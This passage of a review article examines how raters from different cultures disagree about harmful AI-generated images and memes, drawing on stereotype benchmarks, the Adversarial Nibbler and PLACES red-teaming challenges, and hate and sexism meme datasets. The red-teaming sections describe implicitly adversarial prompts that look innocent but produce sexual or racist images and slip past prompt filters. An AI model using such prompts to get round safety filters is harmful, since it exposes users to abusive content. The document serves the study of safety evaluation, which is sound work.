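Even insiders often disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.32 for the match to the prompt, 0.28 for quality and 0.36 for the overall score. These figures don't cover the stereotype question. Nayak and colleagues also point out that each rater saw only one picture per model and prompt, which makes stereotypes hard to identify. For example, a model that always draws Iranian women in headscarves is stereotyping, but a rater who sees only one of those pictures may find it unremarkable.

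The overall score would be a poor target for a reward model meant to reduce stereotypes, because it correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) than with the presence of a stereotype (−0.21). A model trained to predict the score would mainly learn to reward images that match the prompt.

### Reasons that a scale does not record

Flagging an image as a stereotype doesn't show what an insider noticed in it. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (*AI's Regimes of Representation*, 2023) held focus groups with 36 people who had close knowledge of Pakistan (15), India (13) or Bangladesh (8). Participants first discussed good and bad portrayals of their cultures and suggested prompts. In a second session, each reviewed pictures from four or five prompts, four per prompt.

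Some objections were to images that confused neighbouring countries. Pictures for "Bangladeshi Language Day" contained Hindi text instead of Bengali, and pictures of the Bangladesh Liberation War showed men in turbans who looked to one participant like Indian soldiers. A rater in Ohio might well find nothing wrong with either, but the confusion was a familiar slight to a Bangladeshi participant who had grown up being mistaken for an Indian.

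Other objections reflected divisions within a country. An academic from India's Dalit community, long at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, said that the pictures of Dalit daily life showed only dirt and hardship and left out songs, dances and celebrations. When prompted for a Dalit family celebrating Diwali, the model generated an upper-caste celebration. An upper-caste Indian rater would count as an insider in CulturalFrames but might not notice this. Recruiting by nationality can therefore miss the people who know most about a particular stereotype.

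Participants also worried about how the pictures would affect other people's beliefs. An Indian woman said that when she travelled, people asked her whether India was full of slums, as in the film *Slumdog Millionaire*. She was concerned that image models would make such assumptions more common. Raters might not report this concern if they are asked only how harmful they personally find a picture.

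These discussions reveal possible reasons for disagreement but can't show how common each is. The participants spoke English, nearly half were academic researchers, and Qadri and colleagues suspect that many were urban and upper-class. The first session may also have primed them to look for faults. No outsiders judged the same pictures, so the study can't show that outsiders would have missed what the participants saw.

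### One street in Peshawar

For the prompt "People spending their day in Peshawar", Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E produced images of dusty streets with signs of poverty. A Pakistani participant in the focus groups had hoped to see the city's markets, old frescoes and carved woodwork, and complained of getting "a dusty street with a few rickshaws".

An outsider who knows little about Peshawar might find the same picture accurate, because it shows people and a street, and the poverty may fit what he has seen in films. On the CulturalFrames form, he could give the match a score of 1 and report no stereotype. The Pakistani participant could give it 0.5, say that implicit elements were missing, and mark the picture as stereotypical.

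If a Pakistani woman who considered a picture harmful rated it alongside four people from outside Pakistan who saw no harm in it, an average or majority vote would probably label it safe, whereas five Pakistanis who shared her view would label it unsafe.

But they might not share it. Someone who spends their days on a street like this could find the picture accurate and see frescoes and carved wood as a tourist's idea of the city. Both could be right about the picture and still disagree about whether a model should keep producing images like it.

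The raters in ViSAGe could not have made the Pakistani participant's objection, because they didn't know which place or nationality the prompt named. They could have ticked "poor", but they had no reason to notice that the frescoes were missing.

### A current benchmark checked by twelve students

Some recent research relies on a much narrower pool of raters. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image models fall back on stereotypes and whether users can override them. Each of its 1,831 scenes has three prompts. One scene, for example, has "a mover helping with relocation", a version that specifies a man and a version that specifies a woman.

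Qwen-Image, an image model from the Chinese company Alibaba, drew the stereotype in 52% of the neutral pictures and its opposite in 5%. In scenes where all three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for it but only 54% of requests for the opposite. The researchers had selected scenes in which Qwen-Image tended to draw the stereotype, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. But they suggest that newer models still have the tendency towards stereotypes that ViSAGe found in a 2022 model.

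Software judges labelled the pictures. To check the software, the researchers had twelve unpaid student volunteers from their own research group rate pictures from 100 of the scenes without knowing which prompt produced each one. The students recognised the association as a real stereotype in 76% of their answers, and their picture ratings correlated with each other at 0.65 on average. The software's scores correlated with the students' average ratings at 0.76 and 0.78.

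This is reasonable evidence that the software's output mostly matched these students' judgments, but weak evidence about people elsewhere. The benchmark takes its stereotypes from two English-language datasets that mostly reflect the United States, so it would probably miss a stereotype familiar only in Pakistan. The students barely agreed on scenes about nationality (alpha = 0.11, compared with 0.65 for gender), but there were only two of these among the 100 scenes, too few to show whether nationality is generally harder to judge.

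Dai and colleagues excluded a thirteenth student because the student's average correlation with the other raters was about 0.3, below their preset threshold of 0.4. As with the raters flagged in DIVE, the student may have been careless or had a different view. The exclusion made the remaining raters appear to agree more.

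## Harmful images found by crowdsourced red-teaming

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the prompts or pictures, and raters reacted to them. In red-teaming, people try to make a system fail in order to find its flaws. When members of the public red-team an image model, they write their own prompts and report any picture they consider harmful, so they can report harms no researcher thought to ask about.

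### Harmless-looking prompts

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round of the challenge that later supplied DIVE's pictures. The challenge asked for "implicitly adversarial" prompts, which look innocent but produce harmful pictures. For example, a prompt about people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people, and prompts that mentioned a beach produced nudity. A user could write either prompt without wanting such a picture, and a filter that checks only the prompt may not block it.

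Readers differ on whether a prompt looks harmless. For 48% of submissions, fewer than three of the five policy raters considered the prompt itself safe.

For each prompt, participants saw up to 12 pictures from several image models. They picked a harmful one, then named the type of harm and the group it targeted, if any. They also explained how the prompt had worked and rewrote it to describe what the picture really showed. Between July and October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 of them submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One person submitted about 37% of the pairs, so the analysis included only a random sample of those.

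The challenge's organisers didn't ask participants about their demographics. Visits to its website suggest that 58% were in North America, 21% in Asia, 13% in Europe and 7% in Latin America, with almost none in Africa. The organisers mostly sought out academics, offering them a place on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop.

### Stereotypes that policy raters did not confirm

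Fourteen professional raters with safety training checked the submissions. Quaye and colleagues thought it unethical to require volunteers to judge other people's harmful pictures, but they acknowledge that the professionals were probably a much less diverse group. The table shows how many pairs received each harm label.

| Type of harm | From the submitter | From at least one policy rater | From at least three |
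|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

Submitters and policy raters largely agreed about nudity, but not about stereotypes. Submitters reported stereotypes in 407 pairs, while a majority of policy raters used that label for only three. Some of this gap may come from raters choosing a different category, since individual raters used the hate label more often than submitters did. The columns also count labels across the whole dataset, so the 150 pairs that at least one rater labeled as stereotypes may not all be among the submitters' 407.

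The raters seem to have been careful. The researchers mixed in test items with known answers, and the raters got 92% of the image safety questions on these items right, though this shows only that they applied the intended standard.

Raters also seem to have noticed the groups in the pictures without seeing harm to them. In 219 pairs, at least two raters ticked nationality as an attribute that the picture targeted, but the raters' combined label was "safe" for 68% of those pairs. A majority of raters ticked "body type", which includes hair and skin colour, for 1,351 pairs, while submitters ticked it for 86. Raters were probably ticking whatever attributes the picture showed, whether or not it insulted anyone.

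### Submissions without a single "unsafe" vote

In their 2024 study, Rastogi and colleagues counted the policy raters' votes on a larger set of 5,219 Nibbler pairs:

| "Unsafe" votes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 1,768 | 447 | 219 | 196 | 281 | 2,308 |

All five policy raters agreed with the submitter on 44% of the pairs, and none did on 34%. A pair with no "unsafe" votes didn't necessarily get five "safe" votes, because raters could also answer "unsure".

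Occasional mistakes by individual raters can't explain why so many pairs received no "unsafe" votes. Overall, 54% of the votes were "unsafe". If each pair's five votes were independent draws at that rate, only about 2% of pairs would have received no "unsafe" votes. Whatever led the raters to pass these pictures usually affected all five of them.

The raters may all have lacked the submitter's local knowledge. Quaye and colleagues say that they didn't always know the context behind a submission and had no trained raters in many of the places where participants lived. The raters' safety policy may also not have covered the harm, so a rater could understand why a picture insults Somalis and still find no rule against it.

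Another possible reason is that participants saw up to 12 pictures for a prompt, but raters saw only the one submitted. Stereotypes are harder to recognise in a single picture, as in CulturalFrames. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset covers harm in single pictures but misses harm in how a model depicts a group overall.

Some of the submissions were probably just weak. Participants earned 0.2 points for each policy rater who called the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, and lost nothing if all five disagreed with them, so they had little reason not to submit a doubtful picture. The same rule also discouraged them from looking for harms that the raters might not recognise. Nudity was a better way to earn points than an insult known only in Lagos, so the dataset may contain fewer local harms than participants could have found.

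Aroyo and Smith-Loud (2024), in *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*, report that 83 of the 111 participants in the challenge's second round came from sub-Saharan Africa. That round produced 3,716 prompts. Adding the first round's 1,518 pairs gives 5,234, close to the table's 5,219, so the table probably covers both rounds. In the first round, a majority of policy raters called the picture safe in 29% of pairs. In the table, 47% of pairs have fewer than three "unsafe" votes. If the table does cover both rounds, the policy raters must have passed roughly half of the second round's pictures.

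That increase could mean that African participants reported harms the raters didn't know about. It could also be because the organisers had set challenges on themes such as stereotypes, which policy raters had rarely confirmed even in the first round.

The votes alone can't distinguish between these explanations. But DIVE's crowd raters found harm in many bias pictures that the policy raters had passed, so weak submissions are probably not the only explanation.

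### Four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India

For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues recruited students at universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), Mangalore (Karnataka, India) and Phagwara (Punjab, India). They used nearly the same submission form as Nibbler but added workshops on AI safety, where students discussed local symbols that an image model might get wrong. Lecturers supervised the students and checked their submissions. The resulting dataset, PLACES, is much larger than the one from Nibbler's first round.

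| | Nibbler, first round | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-image pairs | 1,518 | 26,139 |
| Submitters | 88 | 524 |
| Location | Mostly North America, Asia and Europe | Ghana, Nigeria, Karnataka and Punjab |
| Reward | Leaderboard points, chance to publish | Mostly money |
| Checked by | Five policy raters per pair | University supervisors |

The true number of PLACES submitters may be higher than 524, because 58% of the Karnataka records have no submitter ID.

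The students reported mainly stereotypes and relatively few sexual pictures, whereas submitters in Nibbler's first round labelled more than half of their pairs sexually explicit. In weekly reviews, the researchers had asked the students for prompts based on their own lives and surroundings and discouraged familiar ones, such as those that used red paint to suggest blood. The mix of harms partly reflects this coaching, so it doesn't show which harms people in Kano or Mangalore worry about most.

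The local approach produced different prompts, with only 83 appearing in both PLACES and the Nibbler data used for comparison. But 74% of the Nibbler prompts contained a culturally specific term, compared with 58% in PLACES. Many of Nibbler's terms referred to art, while the students' terms more often concerned food, places, rituals and social life. Counting cultural references would therefore have made Nibbler look more culturally varied than PLACES.

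PLACES can't show how often policy raters would have agreed with the students, because no policy raters judged the pictures. The researchers ran ShieldGemma 2, an automatic image checker, which passed 55.5% of the pictures, including 85% of those that students had labelled sexually explicit. The checker may have missed nudity, or the students may have used a broader definition of sexual content. For example, one participant objected to "sexual intimacy" in a picture of two people sharing an umbrella in the rain.

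### Harms without a category

The form offered the same four types of harm as Nibbler's, plus "other" with a space for comments. About 15% of PLACES submissions, or some 4,000, included comments. Rastogi and colleagues had a language model group these comments by theme, then read up to ten examples from each of 60 groups per region. They left out Nigeria, where only 0.3% of submissions had comments. They warn that the model may have missed themes less familiar in Western countries.

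Many of the complaints concerned religious rules. Participants reported pictures of people wearing sandals in a Hindu temple and of a Sikh man smoking beside the Golden Temple in Amritsar. Others concerned laws and manners. One picture showed India's flag used as a blanket, and another showed an African man waving with his left hand, which a participant in Ghana said people there frown upon.

Some pictures showed bad omens or broken taboos. Participants in Punjab reported pictures of broken mirrors and black cats crossing roads. Someone in Karnataka reported a picture of a monitor lizard inside a house because people there believe it brings harm when it enters. Participants in Ghana objected to a picture of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which is taboo.

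These pictures may contain no nudity, blood or hate symbols, and a picture of fishermen at work isn't a stereotype in the usual sense. Rastogi and colleagues call this mismatch between standard harm categories and a community's moral boundaries "normative dissonance".

The comments also describe errors that not everyone would recognize. A model asked to draw the goddess Saraswati gave her a guitar instead of her traditional veena. Another request was for a surgeon from the Ewe, a West African people, performing heart surgery. The model drew a White man operating on a sheep.

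These complaints call for different responses from a developer. When a participant in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect, the model drew a child shaking hands, but the participant expected the child to touch the elder's feet. The participant would have welcomed the right picture, so the developer can fix this by making the model more accurate. The prompt about sandals in a temple described the offensive act, and the model drew it correctly. To prevent that picture, the developer would have to refuse a request that looks harmless to most people outside the religion.

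Refusing to generate an image that one person finds harmful could offend other people. One reported prompt described a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. The participant saw a religious violation, but another resident might see neighbours getting along and resent the refusal. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases.

### The cat's eye

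During the PLACES workshops, some Nigerian participants said a generated picture of a cat's eye was harmful because people there associate cats with witchcraft. The prompt was in Pidgin, an English-based language widely spoken in Nigeria. Aroyo and Smith-Loud had described what seems to be the same case two years earlier, in their account of Nibbler's African round, so the two reports probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

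According to the earlier account, the participants worried that the picture could frighten children or superstitious people. They may not have been frightened themselves. On DIVE's form, such a participant might rate harm to themselves as 0 and harm to others as 3.

Even one such report shows a kind of harm that the form had no category for, and a developer who had never heard of it can now ask more people about it. But it doesn't show how many people in Kano share the concern, because those who saw nothing wrong had no reason to submit anything, and not everyone who objects files a report. Suppose 100 students see the cat's eye. The dataset will contain two reports if only two students object and both report it, but also if 80 object and only two report it.

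How universities paid students could also affect the number of reports. Universities in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt, while those in India paid a fixed amount but set weekly quotas. A student two submissions short at the end of the week might report an image of a broken mirror that hardly bothered her. Supervisors could reject such reports, but each university had agreed to deliver 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks.

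The participants were also not typical of their communities. Nibbler's were volunteers, many of them probably academics, and everyone who submitted to PLACES was a university student. PLACES notes that students are younger and better educated than their neighbours and have probably seen more Western media. An older market trader in Kano, for example, might object to more images than the students did, or to different ones.

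Some participants also reported images as offensive to communities they may not have belonged to. A participant in Punjab considered a picture of a Tamil man cutting his nails on a Thursday ominous, and another participant objected to a picture of someone chewing gum in Singapore because it is illegal there. These reports may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence of what Tamils or Singaporeans would find harmful than reports from members of those groups.

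PLACES can't measure differences between its four regions either, because its design is nested, like that of CulturalFrames. Participants in Nigeria used the hate and harassment label more often than those elsewhere, but they may have written more prompts about ethnic conflict. DIVE's crossed design avoids this problem, but its raters lived in Britain and the United States, where nearly everyone would probably give a cat's eye a 0.

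## Disagreement over hateful and misogynous memes

Many memes depend on local knowledge, just as a picture of a cat suggests witchcraft only to people who know the association. Memes are also hard to label because a harmless picture and a harmless caption may become an insult when combined. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love the way you smell today" written over a picture of a skunk. If the caption named a religious group, the same joke would attack everyone in it.

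In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed raters in five countries another meme, captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the Germans labelled it hate speech. After New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, people filed about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and a bitter argument over refugees followed. A rater in Mexico who hasn't heard of this may see only a remark about a party.

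Irony adds to the disagreement, because a meme can repeat a prejudice to mock it. Two raters with the same values may give such a meme opposite labels because they disagree about what its maker meant.

### Datasets that settled disagreement before release

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook made 10,000 memes to test whether software can interpret a picture and its caption together. They started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States, picked out the memes and rebuilt them with licensed stock photos. For hateful memes, they also tried to make harmless versions by changing either the picture (replacing a skunk with roses) or the caption (to "skunks have a very particular smell").

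The raters came from an annotation company. They had four hours of training on a written definition of hate speech, then three practice rounds with feedback. Their labels are prescriptive because they follow this definition, under which a meme is hateful if it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or disability. Attacking a terrorist group doesn't count, but equating that group with an ethnicity does.

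Raters answered "definitely hateful", "not sure" or "definitely not hateful". Kiela and colleagues write that three raters judged each meme, but also that they collected five ratings for each. If the raters mostly agreed, the majority decided the label. If they were badly split, for example with two votes for "definitely hateful" and three for "definitely not", an expert chose the label. If the experts disagreed too, the researchers discarded the meme.

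The raters' Cohen's kappa was 0.684, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even after the researchers had discarded the memes that divided the experts, a new set of raters with the same kind of training matched only 84.7% of the final labels on the test memes. Half of the test memes are hateful, so chance agreement is 50%, and 84.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69.

The dataset provides only one label per meme, so researchers can't use it to find out whether women objected to memes that men found acceptable. It is also missing some of the memes that would be most useful for studying disagreement.

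Training can produce much of the agreement that such datasets report. For *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) had 15 raters label 3,544 memes about COVID-19 as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful. The raters were linguists and language technology researchers, ten men and five women. Three people rated each meme, and a fourth joined when they disagreed too much. In a trial on 200 memes, the average kappa among three of the raters was 0.30. It rose to 0.70 after the raters had discussed and practised the definitions.

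The same three raters labeled memes before and after training, so the rise in kappa probably reflects what they had learned. However, the memes were different, and kappa depends on the mix of items. Detailed guidelines had a similar effect in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Training may have corrected misunderstandings, but it may also have taught raters to set aside objections that the definition didn't cover. The kappas can't show how much of each happened.

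In *AHA-MEMES*, Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026) collected Arabic memes from four social media platforms and had an annotation company label 5,000 of them. The three raters were native Arabic speakers who went through several rounds of training while the researchers refined the guidelines. The definition of hate closely follows Facebook's. Agreement between the raters (kappa) was 0.91 on whether a meme was hateful, 0.75 on the type of attack, and 0.67 on whether a harmless meme was humour, sarcasm or something else.

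A kappa of 0.91 is remarkably high for memes, and the selection of memes may be part of the reason. A language model first sorted 71,000 memes into hateful and not hateful, and the researchers used its answers to select the 5,000. If the model recognised mainly obvious hate, the raters had fewer difficult cases to judge. Many of these memes may also have been easy to classify from their captions alone. Software that read only the text scored 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adding the picture raised this only to 0.73.

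Three people also can't represent everyone who reads Arabic. One meme in the dataset contrasts Kuwaitis in 2020, who say that Egyptians are there to serve them, with Kuwaitis in 1990. The joke depends on knowing that Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and that Egypt sent troops to help drive it out. The dataset labels the meme as hateful mockery of both nationalities. A Kuwaiti, an Egyptian and a Moroccan might all understand the reference and still disagree about whether the meme is hateful, but a single label would not show that. Kmainasi and colleagues cite the disagreement between countries that Bui and colleagues found as a reason memes are hard to label.

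### The same memes in five countries

Bui and colleagues showed the same 300 memes to raters in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. This is a crossed design, unlike those of CulturalFrames and PLACES.

The memes came from an English-language website where people add captions to popular pictures. The researchers chose 45 pictures on 15 topics, such as Islam, Mexico and feminism. They left out captions that relied on wordplay, which is hard to translate. They then used Google's translation software to translate the rest into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and two native speakers of each language checked the results.

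The 445 raters came from Prolific. They had to be native speakers who lived in the country they represented, had spent most of their lives there and considered themselves to belong to one culture. The researchers relaxed the residence rule for India and China. Each rater received the United Nations' definition of hate speech with examples, then labelled memes as "hate speech", "non-hate speech" or "I don't know". At least five people from each country rated each meme, and the majority decided that country's label. The researchers broke ties by adding raters.

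Americans labelled the fewest memes as hate speech (51%), followed by Mexicans (55%), Germans (59%), Indians (60%) and Chinese raters (63%). On average, any two countries gave the same label 74% of the time. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes.

Indians labelled more memes as hate speech than Americans did, but each group also labelled some that the other did not. They disagreed on 33% of the memes, and their rates of "hate speech" labels differed by nine points, so Indians alone labelled about 21% of the memes as hate speech and Americans alone about 12%. Lowering the threshold of a filter based on American labels would therefore catch some of the memes that Indians objected to, but it would still block others that Indians considered acceptable.

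Majority votes of five people are also unstable, so two groups would disagree fairly often even if nationality made no difference. To measure this, the researchers mixed the ratings from all five countries, drew two groups of five for each meme and compared their majority labels. They repeated this 30,000 times. The mixed groups agreed on 79% of memes on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. The 67% agreement between the United States and India is about six standard deviations lower, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Seven of the ten pairs of countries agreed significantly less than the mixed groups.

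But the mixed groups still disagreed on 21% of the memes. Disagreement between two countries averaged 26%, and it was 33% between the United States and India. As in DIVE, group membership had a clear effect, but much of the disagreement would have occurred without it.

Agreement also depended on the subject:

| Category | Average agreement | United States and Germany | Lowest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
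| Religion | 78% | 83% | United States and India, 74% |
| Ethnicity | 77% | 81% | United States and India, 70% |
| Political issues | 75% | 77% | United States and China, 61% |
| Nationality | 69% | 72% | United States and India, 62% |
| LGBTQ+ | 61% | 73% | United States and China, 42% |

American and German raters agreed most in every category. American and Chinese raters gave the same label to 42% of the LGBTQ+ memes, so they gave opposite labels more often than matching ones. However, this category covers only transgender people and uses three pictures. If the topics were about equal in size, it has roughly 20 memes, and the two groups matched on about eight. The result suggests a large difference but doesn't measure it precisely, and it may not hold for memes about gay or bisexual people.

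The high agreement on religion has a similar limit. The memes were about Christianity, Islam and Judaism, while six in ten of the Indian raters were Hindu. Memes about Hinduism might have divided Indians and Americans much more.

### Whether culture explains the differences

Bui and colleagues showed seven people memes that Americans and Indians had labelled differently and asked them to write down possible reasons for the differences. All seven spoke Hindi and English, had been born in one country and lived in the other, and felt that they belonged to both cultures.

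One of the researchers condensed these explanations into 37 short codes, and a hired rater independently applied the codes to the memes again. The researchers then grouped them into six themes:

- Sensitivity about minority groups and differences in social norms or values together made up 53.6% of the reasons.
- Historical or political context and stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries made up 31%.
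- Ambiguous or inconsistent labelling made up 10.3%.
- Language errors made up 5.2%.

The researchers conclude that the disagreements were largely cultural, because the first four themes account for about 85% of the reasons. The small share of language errors suggests that translation caused few of the disagreements.

However, the seven people knew that the countries had disagreed, and the researchers asked them why. People asked this can usually think of a cultural reason, even if the labels differed only because one of the Indian raters happened to be strict. Mixed groups disagreed on about 63 of the 300 memes, while the United States and India disagreed on about 99, so chance probably contributed to far more than 10% of the cases. A fairer test would have included some memes on which two random groups of Americans had disagreed, without telling the seven people which memes those were.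 If they had offered cultural reasons for those memes too, their explanations would be weak evidence.

The raters also differed in age and education. About 30% of the Americans were under 30, compared with 61% to 76% in the other countries. Around 93% of the Indian and Chinese raters had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 54% of the Americans. Age alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the Americans agreed most with the Germans, who were much younger. Education could explain some of it, because the Americans differed most from the two highly educated groups. But in the text study by Li and colleagues, more educated people found prompts less harmful, whereas here the more educated Indian and Chinese raters labelled more memes as hate speech than the Americans did.

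The choice of memes probably also affected the size of the differences. Two people from one country first rated each candidate meme, and the researchers drew 20% of the final set from memes on which those two disagreed, so the set may be more divisive than an ordinary feed. All the memes came from a mostly English-language site, and the political topics, feminism and law enforcement, came from a list of issues in American elections. Memes that Indians make for each other, with jokes about caste or regional politics, might produce larger differences or just confuse raters elsewhere.

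### Six raters for each sexist meme

Research on misogynous memes has moved from giving each meme a single label towards recording raters' disagreement. In MAMI, a 2022 competition, teams used software to decide whether English-language memes were misogynous and to identify the type of misogyny. Elisabetta Fersini, who led MAMI, later co-wrote *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023), about software that learns from conflicting labels. That work used tweets, and its data included each rater's answer, gender and age group.

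The tweets came from EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish. *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers added memes that year. They searched Google Images for 250 terms that tend to bring up sexist memes and removed duplicates, advertisements and images without text. For each meme, they recruited six raters on Prolific, a man and a woman from each of three age bands (18–22, 23–45, and 46 or over). They released all six answers, along with the raters' education, ethnicity and country of residence.

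Plaza and colleagues balanced the raters to reduce bias from gender and age, but the balance doesn't match the general population. People aged 18 to 22 cast a third of the votes, although they make up far less than a third of adults, so they influence the majority vote more than they would in a representative sample.

Raters first decided whether a meme was sexist. If they judged it sexist, they also chose the maker's intention and one or more of five categories, such as objectification. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes with Eye-Tracking, Heart Rate* (Arcos, Rosso and Gomis-Vicent, 2026) reports agreement for the 3,984 training memes in the 2025 edition. Fleiss' kappa was 0.282 for whether a meme was sexist, about 0.19 for its intention, and lowest for "misogyny and non-sexual violence", at 0.103. For 614 memes (15%), no majority of raters agreed on whether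 the meme was sexist.

These kappas are far below the 0.68 and 0.91 that trained teams reached on hateful memes, and also below the Krippendorff's alphas of 0.39 to 0.47 within each country in *Multi3Hate*. The comparison is rough because the questions, memes and coefficients all differ. Sexism may also be harder to judge than hate speech, because it includes stereotypes that some people regard as compliments.

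The kappa of 0.103 may partly reflect the kappa paradox, since raters seldom used that category. A majority chose it for only 51 of about 2,000 sexist memes. Even so, a developer who asked two raters for examples would probably get quite different lists.

A meme can also count as sexist in EXIST if it shows a sexist situation in order to condemn it. Raters classed 405 of the 2,003 sexist memes (20%) as this "judgmental" kind by majority vote. "Sexist" in EXIST therefore doesn't mean the same as "unsafe" in DIVE. A filter trained to block every meme labelled "sexist" would also remove memes that condemn sexism.

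The intention behind a meme can be hard to tell. One Spanish meme shows a well-known female politician with the question of whether women in power will just do what Margaret Thatcher did. Arcos and colleagues read it as ridiculing the idea of women in power, and its label is "sexist". But someone who disliked Thatcher's policies could read it as a complaint about one politician, or about the idea that electing any woman is progress.

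Arcos and colleagues looked for a more objective signal by recording eye movements, heart rate and brain activity while 16 people in their twenties and thirties viewed the memes. The viewers spent an average of 13.7 seconds on non-sexist memes, 15.8 on directly sexist ones and 17.6 on those that condemned sexism. This fits the idea that irony takes effort to understand, but the researchers didn't control for how complicated the memes were, so longer captions could also explain the extra time.

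Arcos and colleagues also found differences in brain activity between sexist and non-sexist memes. The 2026 edition of the EXIST competition added recordings of brain activity to its data, according to the *EXIST* page of CLEF, the conference that hosts it. In *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026*, Fasulo, Gravina and colleagues (2026) tested 80 measures from these recordings. None distinguished sexist from non-sexist memes after correction for multiple tests, so the team left the recordings out of its system. Arcos and colleagues report that the recordings might still be useful in a more complex model. But both teams sorted the memes by the raters' majority label, so the recordings can't show whether the majority was right.

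### Whether women and men label memes differently

There seems to be no published comparison of how women and men, or younger and older people, labelled the EXIST memes. Arcos and colleagues mention reports that younger people are more tolerant of sexist content, but give no figures. Bui and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of men and women in each country, but compared only the countries.

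The closest evidence comes from a study of text by Jiang and colleagues, which examined sexism labels and raters' attitudes and excluded posts with images. Men's odds of labeling a post sexist were about three times women's, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The model also included the raters' attitudes, so this estimate compares men and women with similar views on feminism and hierarchy. If men hold hostile views more often, men in general could still be less likely than women to label posts sexist.

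Jiang and colleagues relabelled posts from two earlier datasets, one of which used only female raters. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023) describes these raters as 19 women with experience of labelling hate speech. Of the 12 who answered a survey, seven had been targets of online sexism. By majority vote, the original group labelled 299 of 1,200 posts sexist, while the new group of 19 women and 24 men labelled 406 of the same posts sexist.

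The rise in the share of "sexist" labels from 25% to 34% doesn't show that adding men makes a group stricter. The new raters agreed with each other barely more than they would by chance, and random answers would raise the share towards 50%. The first group had also passed a screening test on 200 posts, so experience and selection may matter more than gender here.

The EXIST memes would allow a better test because three women and three men rated each one. Researchers could compare the women's average rating with the men's, or measure whether women agree more with each other than with men. They couldn't measure agreement within narrower groups such as women aged 18 to 22, as is also true of DIVE's smallest groups.

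They could also look at the memes that split the raters three to three. There are 20 ways to choose which three raters said "sexist", and in two of them all the women are on one side and all the men on the other. If gender made no difference, about 10% of the ties, or 61 of the 614, would divide exactly along gender lines. A much higher number would show that balancing the raters had turned some disagreements between women and men into ties.

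## Whether trained raters or automated judges can replace a diverse pool

Asking a diverse group of people about every picture is expensive. DIVE's 707 participants each received $22.50, which comes to about $16 for each of its 1,000 prompt-image pairs, and a developer may want to test far more pictures. Cheaper options include a few policy raters, a safety classifier (software that labels pictures as safe or unsafe), and a general-purpose AI model told to answer as a member of a particular group. Rastogi and colleagues compared all three with DIVE's diverse pool.

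### Policy raters and classifiers on the same pictures

The researchers used the majority vote of the policy raters on each pair. They also ran two classifiers: LlavaGuard, which outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and ShieldGemma 2, which outputs a harm score from 0 to 1 under each of several policies. They counted a picture as unsafe if any of its ShieldGemma 2 scores was above 0.5.

The policy raters called 24% of the pairs unsafe, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. The policy raters' figure is low mostly because DIVE over-represents pairs they had disagreed on. In the full Adversarial Nibbler collection, they called 53% unsafe.

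| Type of harm | Pairs | All three pass | All three flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violent | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 509 (51%) | 88 (9%) |

The rest of the pairs, including more than half of the violent ones, got mixed verdicts. Judging from the totals, about half of the flagged pairs were flagged by only one of the three substitutes, so a developer who chose a different substitute would block quite different pictures. Blocking every pair that any of the three flagged would still let through 68% of the bias pairs.

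### What the substitutes miss

Some of those 307 bias pairs may be harmless, so Rastogi and colleagues checked which ones the diverse pool objected to. They first reduced each pair's 32 or so ratings to one number, the plurality score. As for the GAI, they took the higher of each rater's two scores, then used whichever score the most raters gave. Suppose 32 people rate a picture like this:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
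|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 13 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The plurality score is 0, although 19 of the 32 raters saw some harm. On average, only about 15 raters per pair gave the plurality score, so cases like this may be common.

A cut-off turns the plurality score into a label. With a cut-off of 3, pairs that score 3 or 4 count as unsafe, and a substitute's false-negative rate is the share of these pairs that it labels safe. If 40 bias pairs reach the cut-off and the policy raters label 28 of them safe, their false-negative rate is 70%. Repeating the calculation at other cut-offs gives a curve for each substitute.

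The policy raters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma all had high false-negative rates for bias. The policy raters and LlavaGuard had lower rates for explicit and violent pictures, while ShieldGemma had a lower rate only for explicit ones. ShieldGemma's lower rate may depend on what counts as explicit, because it did not flag most of the pictures that students labelled sexually explicit in PLACES.

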